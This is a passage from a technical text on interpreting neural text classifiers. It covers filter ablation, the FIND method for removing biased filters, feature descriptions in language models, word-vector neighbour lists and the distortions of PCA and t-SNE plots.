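Removing the filter that contributes most to the margin does not change the prediction. Someone who only counted changed predictions would therefore conclude that none of the three filters mattered. A small effect from removing a filter does not show that the network didn't use it.

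In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) compares this problem to a philosopher's example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one at a time suggests that neither did. Mueller also says that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has its own measurable effect. In the classifier example, both effects are visible in the margin but not in the predicted label. It is therefore better to report the change in the margin as well as the number of changed predictions.

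For a single filter and a single text, ablation gives no information beyond the filter's contribution, because setting the pooled value to zero changes the margin by exactly that amount. Ablation is more informative when it covers many texts or several filters at once. A network with 300 filters has too many possible sets to test them all, but if the output layer is linear, one can find the smallest set whose removal reverses a positive prediction by removing filters in order of contribution, largest first, until the margin falls below zero. In the example this takes two filters. A prediction that holds after twenty filters are removed this way draws on evidence from many more filters than one that reverses after the first.

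Mueller also recommends the opposite test, giving a unit a high activation where it normally has a low one. For a filter, one could take reviews where its pooled value is low, raise that value to a level the filter often reaches in other reviews, and count how many predictions change. This can reveal a filter that is strong enough to determine a review's predicted class but usually fires alongside others.

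A filter's pooled value can be replaced with zero, with its average, or with its value from another text. If a filter contributes 2.0 to the margin for this review and 1.5 for the average review, setting it to zero lowers the margin by 2.0, but setting it to its average lowers the margin by only 0.5. The larger figure is the filter's whole contribution to the margin, and the smaller one is the part that distinguishes this review from the average one. If the value comes from another text, the result depends on the text chosen. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat all three methods as different doses of the same intervention, so results from different methods are not directly comparable.

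In large language models, unlike in a one-layer classifier, later parts often seem to compensate when researchers ablate an earlier part, which makes the ablated part look less important than it was. Ahmad and colleagues also studied this problem, using four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two units that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict, then weakened or reversed the signal from those units. Of 81 later units and directions that this signal could reach, 68 responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of those pushed against the signal. Those 52 had already been opposing the signal in the intact model, so the apparent compensation was mostly this existing opposition easing as the signal weakened.

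In Kim's design, no filter receives another's output, so ablating one does not change what the others contribute unless someone then retrains the output layer.

### Letting people choose which filters to switch off

FIND (Lertvittayakumjorn et al., 2020) combines ablation with human judgement. If the class people infer from a filter's n-gram cloud differs from the class its output weights support, the filter is a candidate for removal. To remove a filter, FIND sets that filter's output weights to zero, leaves the other filters unchanged, and retrains the output layer on the original training data.

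Each network had 30 filters, ten each of widths 2, 3 and 4, and used static word vectors. For every task, the researchers trained three networks from different random starts and averaged the results.

The first experiment tested whether people's judgements of the clouds predict how useful the filters are. The networks learned from only 500 Yelp restaurant reviews, so that some filters would be good and others overfitted. Ten crowd workers judged each filter, choosing one of five answers from "mostly positive" to "mostly negative". An answer scored up to 2 points if it agreed with the output weights and down to −2 if it disagreed. The filter with weights of 0.209 and 0.385 averaged −0.7, because some workers thought its cloud was positive.

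The researchers then sorted each network's filters by average score into three ranks of ten, from A (best) to C (worst), and switched off one or two ranks at a time. They did the same with networks trained on 100 Amazon reviews to recognise four product categories. The table gives macro F1, a measure of classification quality that weights all classes equally.

| Ranks switched off | Filters left | Yelp | Amazon products |
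|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| C | 20 | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| B | 20 | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| B and C | 10 | 0.705 | 0.754 |
| A and C | 10 | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| A | 20 | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| A and B | 10 | 0.599 | 0.556 |

The ratings were clearly informative. On Yelp, the ten best-rated filters alone scored 0.705, close to the result for all 30, while the ten worst-rated scored 0.599. The evidence that removing bad filters improves a classifier is much weaker. Switching off the rank C filters raised the Yelp score by 0.011, well within the standard deviation of 0.04 across the three networks, and doing the same on the Amazon reviews lowered the score slightly.

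It is also unclear how much human judgment contributed to the result. A filter's score depends on its output weights as well as its cloud, and a program could rank filters by average contribution without asking anyone. If that ranking predicted the losses equally well, the clouds would have added little, but the paper does not make this comparison.

The same experiment with recurrent networks shows how redundancy can hide a unit's importance. These networks also had 30 units, but switching off 20 of them lowered the Yelp score from 0.799 to 0.763 at worst. Removing the ten best-rated units barely changed it (0.798), and removing the middle ten lowered it slightly more (0.785). Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that their word clouds did not describe these units accurately. They also conclude that the units hold much redundant information, which would make any ranking hard to test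 by ablation.

### Gender bias and unfamiliar data

The second experiment used FIND to reduce gender bias in two tasks. In one, the networks read short biographies and decided whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse. In the other, they decided whether a message was abusive, after training on data in which messages about women were disproportionately labelled abusive. The false positive gap compares the overall false positive rate with the rates for texts that mention men and texts that mention women:

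gap = |overall rate − rate for men| + |overall rate − rate for women|

The false negative gap does the same for false negatives. For the biographies, a false positive is a surgeon the network labels a nurse.

Crowd workers chose the filters to remove, with instructions not to treat gender words as evidence for either class. One annotator then followed a stricter rule and removed every filter whose prominent n-grams contained gender words.

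| Task | Who chose | Filters switched off (average) | Macro F1 | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Nobody | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Occupation | Crowd workers | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Occupation | One annotator | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abuse | Nobody | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abuse | Crowd workers | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
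| Abuse | One annotator | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

The crowd's choices more than halved the false negative gap on the biographies, with little loss of accuracy, but widened the false positive gap on the abuse task by 0.07. That increase is well above the standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03 across networks, so it is probably not due to chance in the three training runs.

Many of the filters in the abuse networks responded to n-grams that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The workers judged these filters relevant to abuse and kept them. When the output layer was retrained on the same biased labels without 12 of the other filters, it may have given the mixed filters more weight. The stricter rule removed the mixed filters, but it switched off 18 of the 30 filters. The false positive gap then fell from 0.232 to 0.205, which is within the variation between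 networks.

The third experiment tested classifiers on texts from a different source. Networks trained on the 20 Newsgroups collection of online discussions learned to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. For the atheism class, many of the prominent words were the names of people who posted often, such as Keith and Schneider. Removing the filters the crowd chose to discard, about 14 per network, lowered macro F1 on other newsgroup posts from 0.853 to 0.828 but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on a separate set of web pages about religion.

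Removing filters helped less in networks trained on clothing reviews, where the crowd chose only six to remove. Macro F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing reviews, but rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on a mixture of products. The gains are statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

### Missing controls and the effect of retraining

FIND's results combine the effects of switching filters off and then retraining the output layer. The appendix gives full results for every task, but none for switching off the same number of randomly chosen filters. This control matters most for the web pages about religion, because removing nearly half the filters makes the network simpler, and a simpler network may generalise better to a new source whichever filters it loses.

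The Yelp experiment has a partial substitute for removing filters at random. Each rank contains ten filters, so the average score after removing a single rank, 0.710, roughly estimates the score after removing ten random filters. Removing rank C gave 0.743, so the choice of filters did seem to matter there. The bias experiments have no such comparison.

Later work on language models shows how much retraining can contribute. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that closely resembles FIND. A small language model, Pythia-70M, learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The researchers found 67 features that influenced its decisions, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, removing those 55 features raised accuracy from 61.9%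 to 88.5%, and retraining then raised it to 93.1%.

When Yin and colleagues repeated this with Gemma-2-9B, a much larger model, removal alone raised accuracy only from 70.8% to 77.1%, but retraining then raised it to 96.0%. Retraining used the same one-sided biographies, so it probably would not have helped without the removal. The best explanation is that the old output weights were tuned to features that no longer existed, and the retrained weights had to rely on the profession. A fair report of an experiment like FIND would give the scores before and after retraining.

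*Sparse Feature Circuits* also includes a stronger comparison than FIND's. The researchers used the gender labels to select the 55 features that did most to predict gender, and removed those instead. Accuracy was again 88.5%, so a person without these labels had chosen as well as a program that had them. This is possibly because the person saw both the texts that activated each feature and the effect of switching it off, while FIND's crowd workers saw only the n-grams.

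### N-grams that predict the class for the wrong reason

A filter can matter a great deal to the decision and still be one that users don't want. In Amazon's clothing reviews, for example, the phrase "my 3 year old" often came from satisfied parents, in sentences such as "my 3 year old son loves this". A filter that detects the phrase therefore has a positive output weight and makes predictions on similar reviews slightly more accurate. But having a three-year-old is no reason to like a product, and the phrase is of little use for classifying restaurant or music reviews.

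If a filter detects an irrelevant pattern that helps predict the labels in one source of reviews, it will look useful both by its output weights and by ablation on held-out reviews from that source, so neither measure can identify the problem. Testing the filter on reviews from another source can reveal it. A person who knows what should count as evidence can also recognise it from the filter's top n-grams, as long as they contain only the irrelevant pattern.

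"His surgical expertise" is harder to judge because it contains both good evidence of the occupation and a gendered word. Most crowd workers considered such n-grams relevant to the occupation, so those filters stayed. Removing them also removes evidence about surgery, though this barely reduced performance on the biographies. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in that a filter may detect both useful and harmful patterns but can only be switched off as a whole.

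Slot scores offer a more precise way to examine a mixed filter. Suppose "his" scores 1.4, "surgical" 2.6 and "expertise" 0.5, for an activation of 4.5, and "her" would score −0.8 in the first slot. Replacing "his" with "her" lowers the activation to 2.3. If the filter's weight difference in favour of "surgeon" is 0.5, the margin falls by 1.1 points. The actual drop may be smaller, because max-pooling can then select a different n-gram. Swapping every gender word in a biography and rerunning the network measures the total effect of gender on the decision, without the need to classify whole filters as good or bad.

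Later tools follow FIND's basic procedure. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) applies it to image classifiers with units for recognisable concepts. In six sessions, computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious. This judgement is easier when each unit stands for one concept than when a single unit responds to both words about surgery and pronouns.

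### Testing named patterns in a second model

Another way to test whether a pattern matters is to add it to a different classifier and see whether that classifier improves. Aubakirova and Bansal did this in *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*. Their network labelled Wikipedia requests as polite or impolite. They listed the requests that most activated each unit and named the patterns they found. Several matched known politeness strategies, such as gratitude ("thanks for the good advice") and direct questions. Two were new and mostly impolite: indefinite pronouns ("am i missing something here?") and repeated punctuation ("now???").

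They then added the two new patterns to an older classifier that relied on hand-written features, from *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013). Its accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.8% on the Wikipedia requests and from 65.2% to 65.7% on requests from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The convolutional network scored 85.8% on Wikipedia and 66.4% on Stack Exchange.

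Only about half of this gain came from the new patterns. In a footnote, Aubakirova and Bansal attribute the rest to removing five old pronoun features that had seemed unimportant in the network.

The test set is also small. It has 436 Wikipedia requests, so a gain of 1.2 percentage points is about five requests, of which the new patterns account for two or three. The standard error of an 83% accuracy on 436 requests is 1.8 points. The comparison is more precise than that because both versions of the classifier labelled the same requests, but five requests are still too few to show that the new version is better. Even if it corrected five errors and made no new ones, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two versions were equally accurate. Accuracy also rose on Stack Exchange, but only by about three requests out of 657.

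A second piece of evidence in the paper doesn't support its claim. Aubakirova and Bansal take the figures in a column headed "In top quartile", 39% for indefinite pronouns and 62% for punctuation, as a sign that the patterns are important. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues defined this column as the share of requests with a given feature that are among the most polite 25%. A random sample would score 25%, and a higher share means more politeness. Yet the punctuation pattern's average politeness score is −0.71, about one standard deviation (0.7) below the mean of 0.

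A mean score of −0.71 is almost impossible to reconcile with 62% of the requests being in the top quarter. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the top quarter begins at about 0.47, so the other 38% of the requests would need to average about −2.6 or lower to produce that mean. The column may instead give the share in the least polite quarter, which would fit a pattern like "helllo?????". Whatever the reason, the figures can't be compared with those in the earlier paper.

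Even a large gain in the second classifier would be only indirect evidence about the network, because a pattern can help to predict politeness even if the network barely uses it and its advantage comes from something else. The paper's heatmaps provide some more direct evidence. They show how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in each word's vector, and in selected examples "somebody" and repeated question marks stood out. A stronger test would replace "???" with "?" in many requests, or switch off the units that respond to "???", and measure the change in the margin.

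### Describing units by their effect on the output

For language models, researchers now also describe a unit by its effect on the output. The output layer scores every token in the vocabulary, so this effect can be given as a list of tokens that the unit makes more or less likely. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared two ways to get this list. One multiplies the unit's vector by the output weights and takes the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other sets the unit to a high activation on 32 random pieces of text and averages the changes in the token scores. A second language model then turns either list into a description.

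What activates a feature can differ greatly from what the feature does to the model's output. One feature activated mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it made the model write about war. It took both observations to suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of features in two ways. To test whether a description matched the inputs that activate a feature, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate it and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. To test whether it matched the feature's effect on outputs, they generated one set of text while amplifying the feature and one for each of two random others. Another model then had to pick the set that matched the description, and guessing would succeed a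 third of the time.

Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test, and those based on effects did better on the output test. For one group of features in the model Gemma-2, descriptions from activating text passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 56% for those from output weights and 55% for those from amplification. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests. The researchers also compared two descriptions for each of 100 features, choosing features for which both descriptions had passed both tests. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23%, the two descriptions covered complementary aspects, in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the other, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

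*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) examines what this difference means for changing a model's behaviour. The paper scored features on how well the tokens that activate them match the tokens they promote, and separately on how much amplifying them raised the probability of the promoted tokens. Few features scored highly on both. Amplifying one that activated on the word "primary" had almost no useful effect, and at high strength it only made the model repeat "school". Another feature reliably promoted "hair", although the tokens that activated it did not suggest this.

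When Arad and colleagues kept only features with a high output score, amplifying them produced the intended words about twice as often. Keeping equally small random sets of features, a kind of control that FIND lacked, brought no significant improvement. This shows that selecting by output score caused the gain.

In a one-layer text classifier, a filter affects the output only through its few output weights, so those weights are enough to show its effect. Printing the weight differences between classes next to the filter's top n-grams shows both what activates the filter and how it affects the decision. In networks with a second convolutional layer, first-layer filters have no output weights of their own. Their effect can be measured with the amplification method, by raising the filter's activation on a few hundred texts and averaging the change in each class score.

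## Listing the nearest neighbours of a word

Filters read word vectors, not words, so what a classifier treats as similar depends partly on where training has put those vectors. The usual way to look at them is to list the words whose vectors are most similar to a given word's vector (its neighbour list). A 2025 course at UMass still taught this as the simplest way to show what a word's vector means. The procedure has five steps:

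1. Choose the probe words (the words whose neighbours the lists will show) before looking at any results.
2. Fix the vocabulary that neighbours can come from, with a minimum frequency.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each probe word and every other word in the vocabulary.
4. Print the k most similar words, with their similarities and their counts in the training texts.
5. Do this for the vectors before and after training, and compare the lists.

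The computation is quick, since each probe word needs only 16,184 similarities in Kim's vocabulary of 16,185 words. A reader's conclusions depend more on the choices made around it.

### Choosing the probe words

Printing only the most striking neighbour lists is as misleading as printing only the most readable lists of top n-grams. For *Embedding Comparator*, Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019) interviewed 13 people who work with embeddings, 11 of whom compared the neighbours of selected items. Many thought their way of selecting items was unprincipled, and some worried that other researchers would see it as cherry-picking.

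Choosing the probe words in advance prevents this. The set should include words the task ought to affect, such as "dull", and words it ought not to affect, such as "Tuesday". If the neighbours of "Tuesday" change as much as those of "dull", the changes probably have little to do with the task.

The drawback is that a fixed set can only confirm or refute what the researcher already had in mind. Boggust and colleagues therefore score every word in the vocabulary by how much its two neighbour lists overlap:

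overlap = (words in both lists) / (different words in the two lists together)

The overlap is 1 if the lists contain the same words and 0 if they have none in common. They applied this measure to a recurrent network that learned to classify film reviews, starting from pre-trained vectors. Before training, the nearest neighbours of "bore" included "carrying", and afterwards they included "boring" and "dull". The number "7" moved closer to favourable adjectives, because reviewers give marks out of ten. "Generous" became more negative, which made sense only once they found sentences such as "I'm being generous giving this movie 2 stars". Few people would have chosen "7" or "generous" as probe words. "Vietnam", "europe" and "cinematographer" hardly changed.

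The words with the lowest overlap are selected as extreme cases, so they exaggerate how much training changed the vocabulary as a whole. Printing the median overlap next to them shows how much a typical word changed.

### Vocabulary, frequency and length

Neighbours can come from the full dictionary of pre-trained vectors or only from words in the classifier's own texts. The second option is better for explaining the classifier's decisions, because the full dictionary includes words that may never appear in the classifier's input.

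Rare words can fill a list of neighbours if no minimum word frequency is set. In one well-known set of pre-trained vectors, the seven nearest neighbours of "frog" include "litoria", "leptodactylidae", "rana" and "eleutherodactylus". These are correct, since they are scientific names for frogs, but they would be useless for explaining a classifier of film reviews. Rare words are a more serious problem in fine-tuned vectors. Madhyastha, Bansal and colleagues (2015) warn in *Mapping Unseen Words to Task-Trained Embedding Spaces* that the vectors of infrequent words tend to overfit, because only a few training examples determine how they move. Requiring at least five or ten occurrences in the training texts would remove most such words.

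It also helps to mark words that had no pre-trained vector, since they can make up a large part of the vocabulary. *Word Embeddings and Their Use In Sentence Classification Tasks* (2016) describes a set of tweets in which almost half the words were missing from word2vec. A static network, which kept random vectors for those words, did much worse on the tweets than one that started with random vectors for all words and trained them.

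How much a word's neighbours appear to change depends on k, the number compared. Kim printed four per word, so replacing one lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.6. Boggust and colleagues use 50 by default. When they compared vectors from English books of different periods, "les" kept the same few French words as its closest neighbours, but this stability was visible only at small values of k. The names of days and months had much larger stable neighbourhoods. Ten neighbours with their similarities are enough for reading, but a larger k is better for computing overlap.

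### How training moves a word vector

Which words end up as neighbours after fine-tuning follows from how training adjusts the vectors. Training reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's prediction is. For one text, the loss is

L = −log P(correct class)

If y(c) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss changes with the score of class c at the rate

∂L/∂s(c) = P(c) − y(c)

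Since filter j's pooled value enters the class scores through the output weights W(c,j), the loss changes with that value at the rate

g(j) = sum over classes of (P(c) − y(c)) × W(c,j)

If a word fills slot t of the n-gram that won the max-pooling, its vector x affects the pooled value through the slot's weights, w(j,t). The gradient for the word's vector is then

∂L/∂x = sum over filters of w(j,t) × g(j)

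The sum covers only the filters whose winning n-gram contains the word and has a positive activation. If the word fills two slots, each adds a term, and a filter that dropout has switched off adds nothing. Training moves the vector a small step in the opposite direction:

x ← x − η × ∂L/∂x

With two classes, the step depends on the filter's weight difference, D = W(positive) − W(negative). For a single filter, it is

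η × P(negative) × D × w(j,t) if the text is positive

−η × P(positive) × D × w(j,t) if the text is negative

In both cases, the probability is the one the network assigned to the wrong class, so the vectors move furthest when that probability is highest.

The two-word example filter from the first section has slots (0.5, 1) and (1, 0) and a weight difference of 0.5. Its network correctly gave "a very good film" a 0.88 probability of being positive, but it also gave "not a good film" a probability of 0.73. With η set to 1, the two texts move the vectors as follows:

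| Word | Step from "a very good film" (positive) | Step from "not a good film" (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| not | – | none |
| a | none | (−0.18, −0.37) |
| very | (0.03, 0.06) | – |
| good | (0.06, 0) | (−0.37, 0) |
| film | none | none |

The misclassified text moves the vector of "good" about six times as far as the correctly classified one, and in the opposite direction. "Not" makes the text negative, but its vector doesn't move, because the winning n-gram was "a good". The vector of "a" moves instead, although "a" has nothing to do with the mistake. A word's vector can therefore drift because of the words that happen to be next to it, and "generous" may have become negative in a similar way.

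Training moves the vectors of two words in the same direction when the words fill the same slots of the same filters under the same label. If "great" replaced "good" in the first text, its step would be (0.04, 0), which is shorter but in the same direction. Over thousands of texts, such steps add a common part to both vectors, which usually makes them more similar. On "a very bad film", the mirror-image filter moves "bad" in the opposite direction, by (−0.06, 0), so "good" and "bad" move apart even though they appear in the same kind of phrase.

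Words that share a label can still move in different directions, as "very" and "good" did. Both helped to make the first text positive, but they filled different slots. Real vectors follow less regular paths than these because the filters' weights also change during training, and Kim's training method scales the step separately for each number in a vector.

### Words that training leaves behind

Without weight decay, the vector of a word that never appears in a winning n-gram during training keeps its initial value. This applies to every word that occurs only in the test texts. Weight decay, which some networks use, shrinks weights slightly at each training step. If it includes the word vectors, as in the version that *Word Vectors II* (Mundra, Peng and colleagues, 2019) describes, an unused vector becomes shorter but keeps its direction, so its cosine similarity to other unused vectors stays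 the same.

A word's neighbour list can change even if training does not move the word itself, because its neighbours may have moved. Mundra and colleagues illustrate this with "telly", "TV" and "television". If only "telly" and "TV" occur in the training texts, training can shift them and the boundary between the classes together, leaving "television" on the wrong side. The new neighbour list for "television" would look like something the classifier had learned about televisions.

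Madhyastha and colleagues measured the effect on the performance of a parser, a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. They trained a small network to predict how fine-tuning would have changed the vectors of words that the parser had not seen in training. Using the predicted vectors raised the share of correct links from 82.06% to 83.20% on web sentences with at least one such word, averaged over five kinds of text. The unadjusted vectors were evidently a poor match for the fine-tuned ones.

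A word's nearest neighbours can change during training because its own vector moved, because other words' vectors moved, or both. The cosine similarity between the word's vectors before and after training helps distinguish these cases. If it is 1 and the neighbours are different, only other words' vectors changed direction. This comparison makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained vectors and keeps the same 300 coordinates. It would be meaningless for two sets of vectors trained from separate random starts, although their neighbour lists could still be compared.

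One can also subtract each word's old vector from its new one and list the words with the most similar differences. Training moved these words in a similar direction, whether or not they started close together. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) applies a similar subtraction to the language model GPT-2 after fine-tuning its top three layers on film reviews. It translates the changes in the weights into words, and often gets terms such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This worked for four of the six kinds of weight it examined.

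### Kim's neighbour table

In 2014, Kim published neighbour lists for five probe words. The lists come from the network trained on the Stanford film-review sentences that keeps two copies of each word vector, one static and one fine-tuned. Both copies start identical, so the static lists also show the neighbours before training.

| Probe word | Static neighbours | Fine-tuned neighbours | In both lists |
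|---|---|---|---|
| bad | good; terrible; horrible; lousy | terrible; horrible; lousy; stupid | 3 |
| good | great; bad; terrific; decent | nice; decent; solid; terrific | 2 |
| n't | os; ca; ireland; wo | not; never; nothing; neither | 0 |
| ! (exclamation mark) | 2,500; entire; jez; changer | 2,500; lush; beautiful; terrific | 1 |
| , (comma) | decasia; abysmally; demise; valiant | but; dragon; a; and | 0 |

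Before training, the nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good". Opposites are often close together in vectors learned from surrounding words. After training, "good" is no longer among the four nearest words, "stupid" is fourth, and the other three keep their order. This is as expected, because the gradient tends to separate words that appear in the same contexts under opposite labels.

The neighbours of "n't" change completely with fine-tuning. Among the original neighbours, "ca" and "wo" are what remains of "can't" and "won't" once the program has split off "n't", while "os" and "ireland" have no obvious connection to it. All four neighbours after fine-tuning are negative words, so training seems to have brought together words with a similar effect on sentiment.

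Kim also writes that "good" is most similar to "bad" in word2vec, but in the table its nearest static neighbour is "great", with "bad" second. The claim holds only in reverse, since the nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good". The ranks can differ even though cosine similarity is symmetric, because each rank also depends on how similar the other words are to the word being looked up.

Suppose three word vectors lie in a plane, with "bad" at 0 degrees, "good" at 40 and "great" at 70. The nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good", with a similarity of 0.77. But "good" is only 30 degrees from "great", a similarity of 0.87, so "bad" comes second in the list for "good". In Kim's lists, too, "good" is more similar to "great" than to "bad", and "bad" is more similar to "good" than to "terrible". A reader who saw only the list for "bad" would think "good" and "bad" were closer than a reader who saw only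 the list for "good", which is a reason to print similarities as well as ranks.

Kim's claim about "nice" is also hard to judge without similarity scores. He considers "good" closer in sentiment to "nice" than to "great", and sees this in the fine-tuned vectors, where "nice" is the nearest neighbour of "good" and "great" is no longer in the top four. The labels distinguish only positive from negative, so they don't directly reward the network for separating mild praise from strong praise. The network may have learned to separate them anyway, but if the top few similarities were almost equal, a tiny change in the vectors could have produced the same change in rank.

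The fine-tuned lists may also misrepresent what the filters in this network respond to. If each filter applies the same weights to both copies of a vector, as Kim's description suggests, it responds to their sum. "Good" and "bad" would then be closer together for the filters than in the fine-tuned lists, because their static copies are still close together. Neighbour lists for the summed vectors would show what the filters receive.

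### Punctuation as an accidental control

The comma and the exclamation mark had no pre-trained vectors, so Kim started them with random ones, which makes their static neighbours accidental. The eight words, from "decasia" to "changer", show what a neighbour list looks like when the probe word's vector contains no information. The top n-grams of a random filter provide a similar comparison for n-gram lists.

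The lists here look like nonsense, but printing the similarities would give a more reliable warning. The cosine similarity between a random vector of 300 numbers and any given word vector has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√300, or 0.058. If the similarities are roughly independent, the highest of 16,184 will typically be about 0.23. A list whose top similarity is near that value may have arisen by chance, even if a reader can find a theme in it.

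Random starting vectors also make the fine-tuned lists easier to interpret. For "bad", the similarity to "terrible" came mostly from word2vec, but any pattern among the new neighbours of the exclamation mark must come from training or chance. "Lush", "beautiful" and "terrific" are all words of praise, which supports Kim's reading that the network associates exclamation marks with effusive expressions. The top neighbour, "2,500", was already on the list before training and is probably left over from the random start, which would mean that the exclamation mark's vector is still fairly close to where it began.

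Kim's conclusion that the network has learned that commas "are conjunctive", meaning that they join things, is less secure. Only two of the four neighbours, "but" and "and", are conjunctions, while "a" is an article and "dragon" is a noun. Still, two conjunctions out of four would be very unlikely in a random draw from 16,185 words. The similarity is also plausible because a comma and "and" can fill the same slot, as in "funny, touching" and "funny and touching".

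However, "but", "a" and "and" are also three of the most common words in English. Like commas, they occur in many winning n-grams under both labels, which may be enough to give them similar vectors. "Very common word" fits three of the four neighbours, while "conjunction" fits only two. A longer list could help to decide between the two explanations. Kim's reading is probably right if "or", "yet" and "while" rank well above "the", "of" and "is", but frequency is the simpler explanation if those common words rank just as high.

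### A large change in neighbours, a small change in accuracy

Kim's network classified 86.8% of the Stanford test sentences correctly with static vectors, 87.2% with fine-tuned vectors and 88.1% with both. Of the 1,821 test sentences, the fine-tuned version got about seven more right than the static version, and the version with both got about 24 more right than the static version.

A gap of seven sentences could easily be chance, but Zhang and Wallace later found a similar one in repeated runs. With the same filter sizes, static vectors averaged 84.89% (84.56% to 85.16%) and fine-tuned ones 85.50% (85.31% to 85.66%). The ranges don't overlap, so the gain from fine-tuning is probably real on this data set, but it doesn't appear on every one. In Zhang and Wallace's appendix, static vectors have a small lead on a set of short opinion phrases, 89.55% to 89.21%, although they describe fine-tuned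 vectors as uniformly better. Kim calls the double network's results across data sets "mixed".

The nearest neighbour of "bad" changed from "good" to "terrible", but accuracy rose by only about half a point, so the static network must already have been able to distinguish "bad" from "good". Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.7 still differ by a vector of length 0.77, and a filter can give that difference a large weight. Finding "good" next to "bad" in a static list is no evidence that the classifier confuses them. The two words' slot scores in the filters that matter would show whether it does.

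### Plotting words before and after training

A plot can show many words at once. In *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016), Aubakirova and Bansal plotted selected politeness words before and after training. Their network started from word2vec vectors of 300 numbers and fine-tuned them on 1,523 Wikipedia requests. The plot's two axes, found by principal component analysis (PCA), are the direction in which the points are most spread out and the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread.

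After training, "hi", "appreciate" and "great" formed a tighter group. "Thanks" stood apart from them, which Aubakirova and Bansal took as a sign of its importance to the decision. "Something" lay near "why" and "what", which are typical of direct and less polite questions. "Please", "could", "would" and "can" moved away from the positive words. The distance between "could" and "would" grew, while that between "can" and "would" stayed the same, so Aubakirova and Bansal suggest that "could" may carry much stronger sentiment.

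In these readings, distance from the positive group means importance for "thanks" but weaker or less consistent politeness for "please". The movement of "could" and "would" is also hard to explain with a simple reading, because requests that begin with "could you" or "would you" are mostly polite in this data. Another explanation comes from the gradient. "Thanks" often comes before "for", and "could" before "you", so they may fill different slots from "great" and move in different directions even under the same label.

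PCA can also mislead, because dropping 298 directions can make two points look closer than they are, though never further apart. The gap between "thanks" and the other positive words is therefore real, at least in straight-line distance, but "something" could be far from "why" in a direction the plot doesn't show. Mundra and colleagues give the example of "Nokia", which can be close to "Samsung" as an electronics company and to "Finland" as a Finnish one. A two-dimensional plot may lose one or both of these relations.

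Changes in distance are even harder to interpret. Suppose "could" and "would" are 5 units apart both before and after training. If they are 1 unit apart on the plot before training and 4 units apart afterwards, they seem to move apart because the plot leaves out the rest of the difference, which shrinks from about 4.9 units to 3 (√(1² + 4.9²) and √(4² + 3²) are both about 5). This can happen because the word vectors rotate relative to the plot, or because the axes are chosen separately for each set of vectors.

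*Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) distinguishes false neighbours, which are close only in the plot, from missing neighbours, which are close only in the full space. Both errors can be very common. Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, measured how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours remain among its ten nearest in a plot, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 70,000 images of handwritten digits, PCA scored 0.007. A plot of a few dozen words will usually score higher because it has far fewer points, but it can't replace a neighbour list.

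The share of the total variance (the spread of the points) that the two plotted directions retain roughly indicates how much the plot loses. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of such methods, reports a share of 6.6% for the vectors of 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs and about 49% for two cell datasets. Aubakirova and Bansal don't give this figure for their plot.

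Another popular method, t-SNE, tries to keep near neighbours together and is much better at it, scoring 0.377 on Han's digits. It is worse than PCA at preserving the overall layout of those digits, and it can create groups that aren't there. According to *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025), it can draw the same clear clusters whether the points are really clustered or all nearly the same distance apart. One person Boggust and colleagues interviewed had stopped using it because "you can tease apart whatever you want from t-SNE".

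A property can also be present in the vectors but absent from the plot. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) examines grammatical categories in 300-dimensional word vectors, and argues that some don't form clusters in t-SNE plots because they account for little of the variance. If a simple classifier can predict such a category well only from all 300 dimensions, the information is there but spread thinly across them. So a plot without a "polite" cluster wouldn't show that the vectors lack information about politeness.

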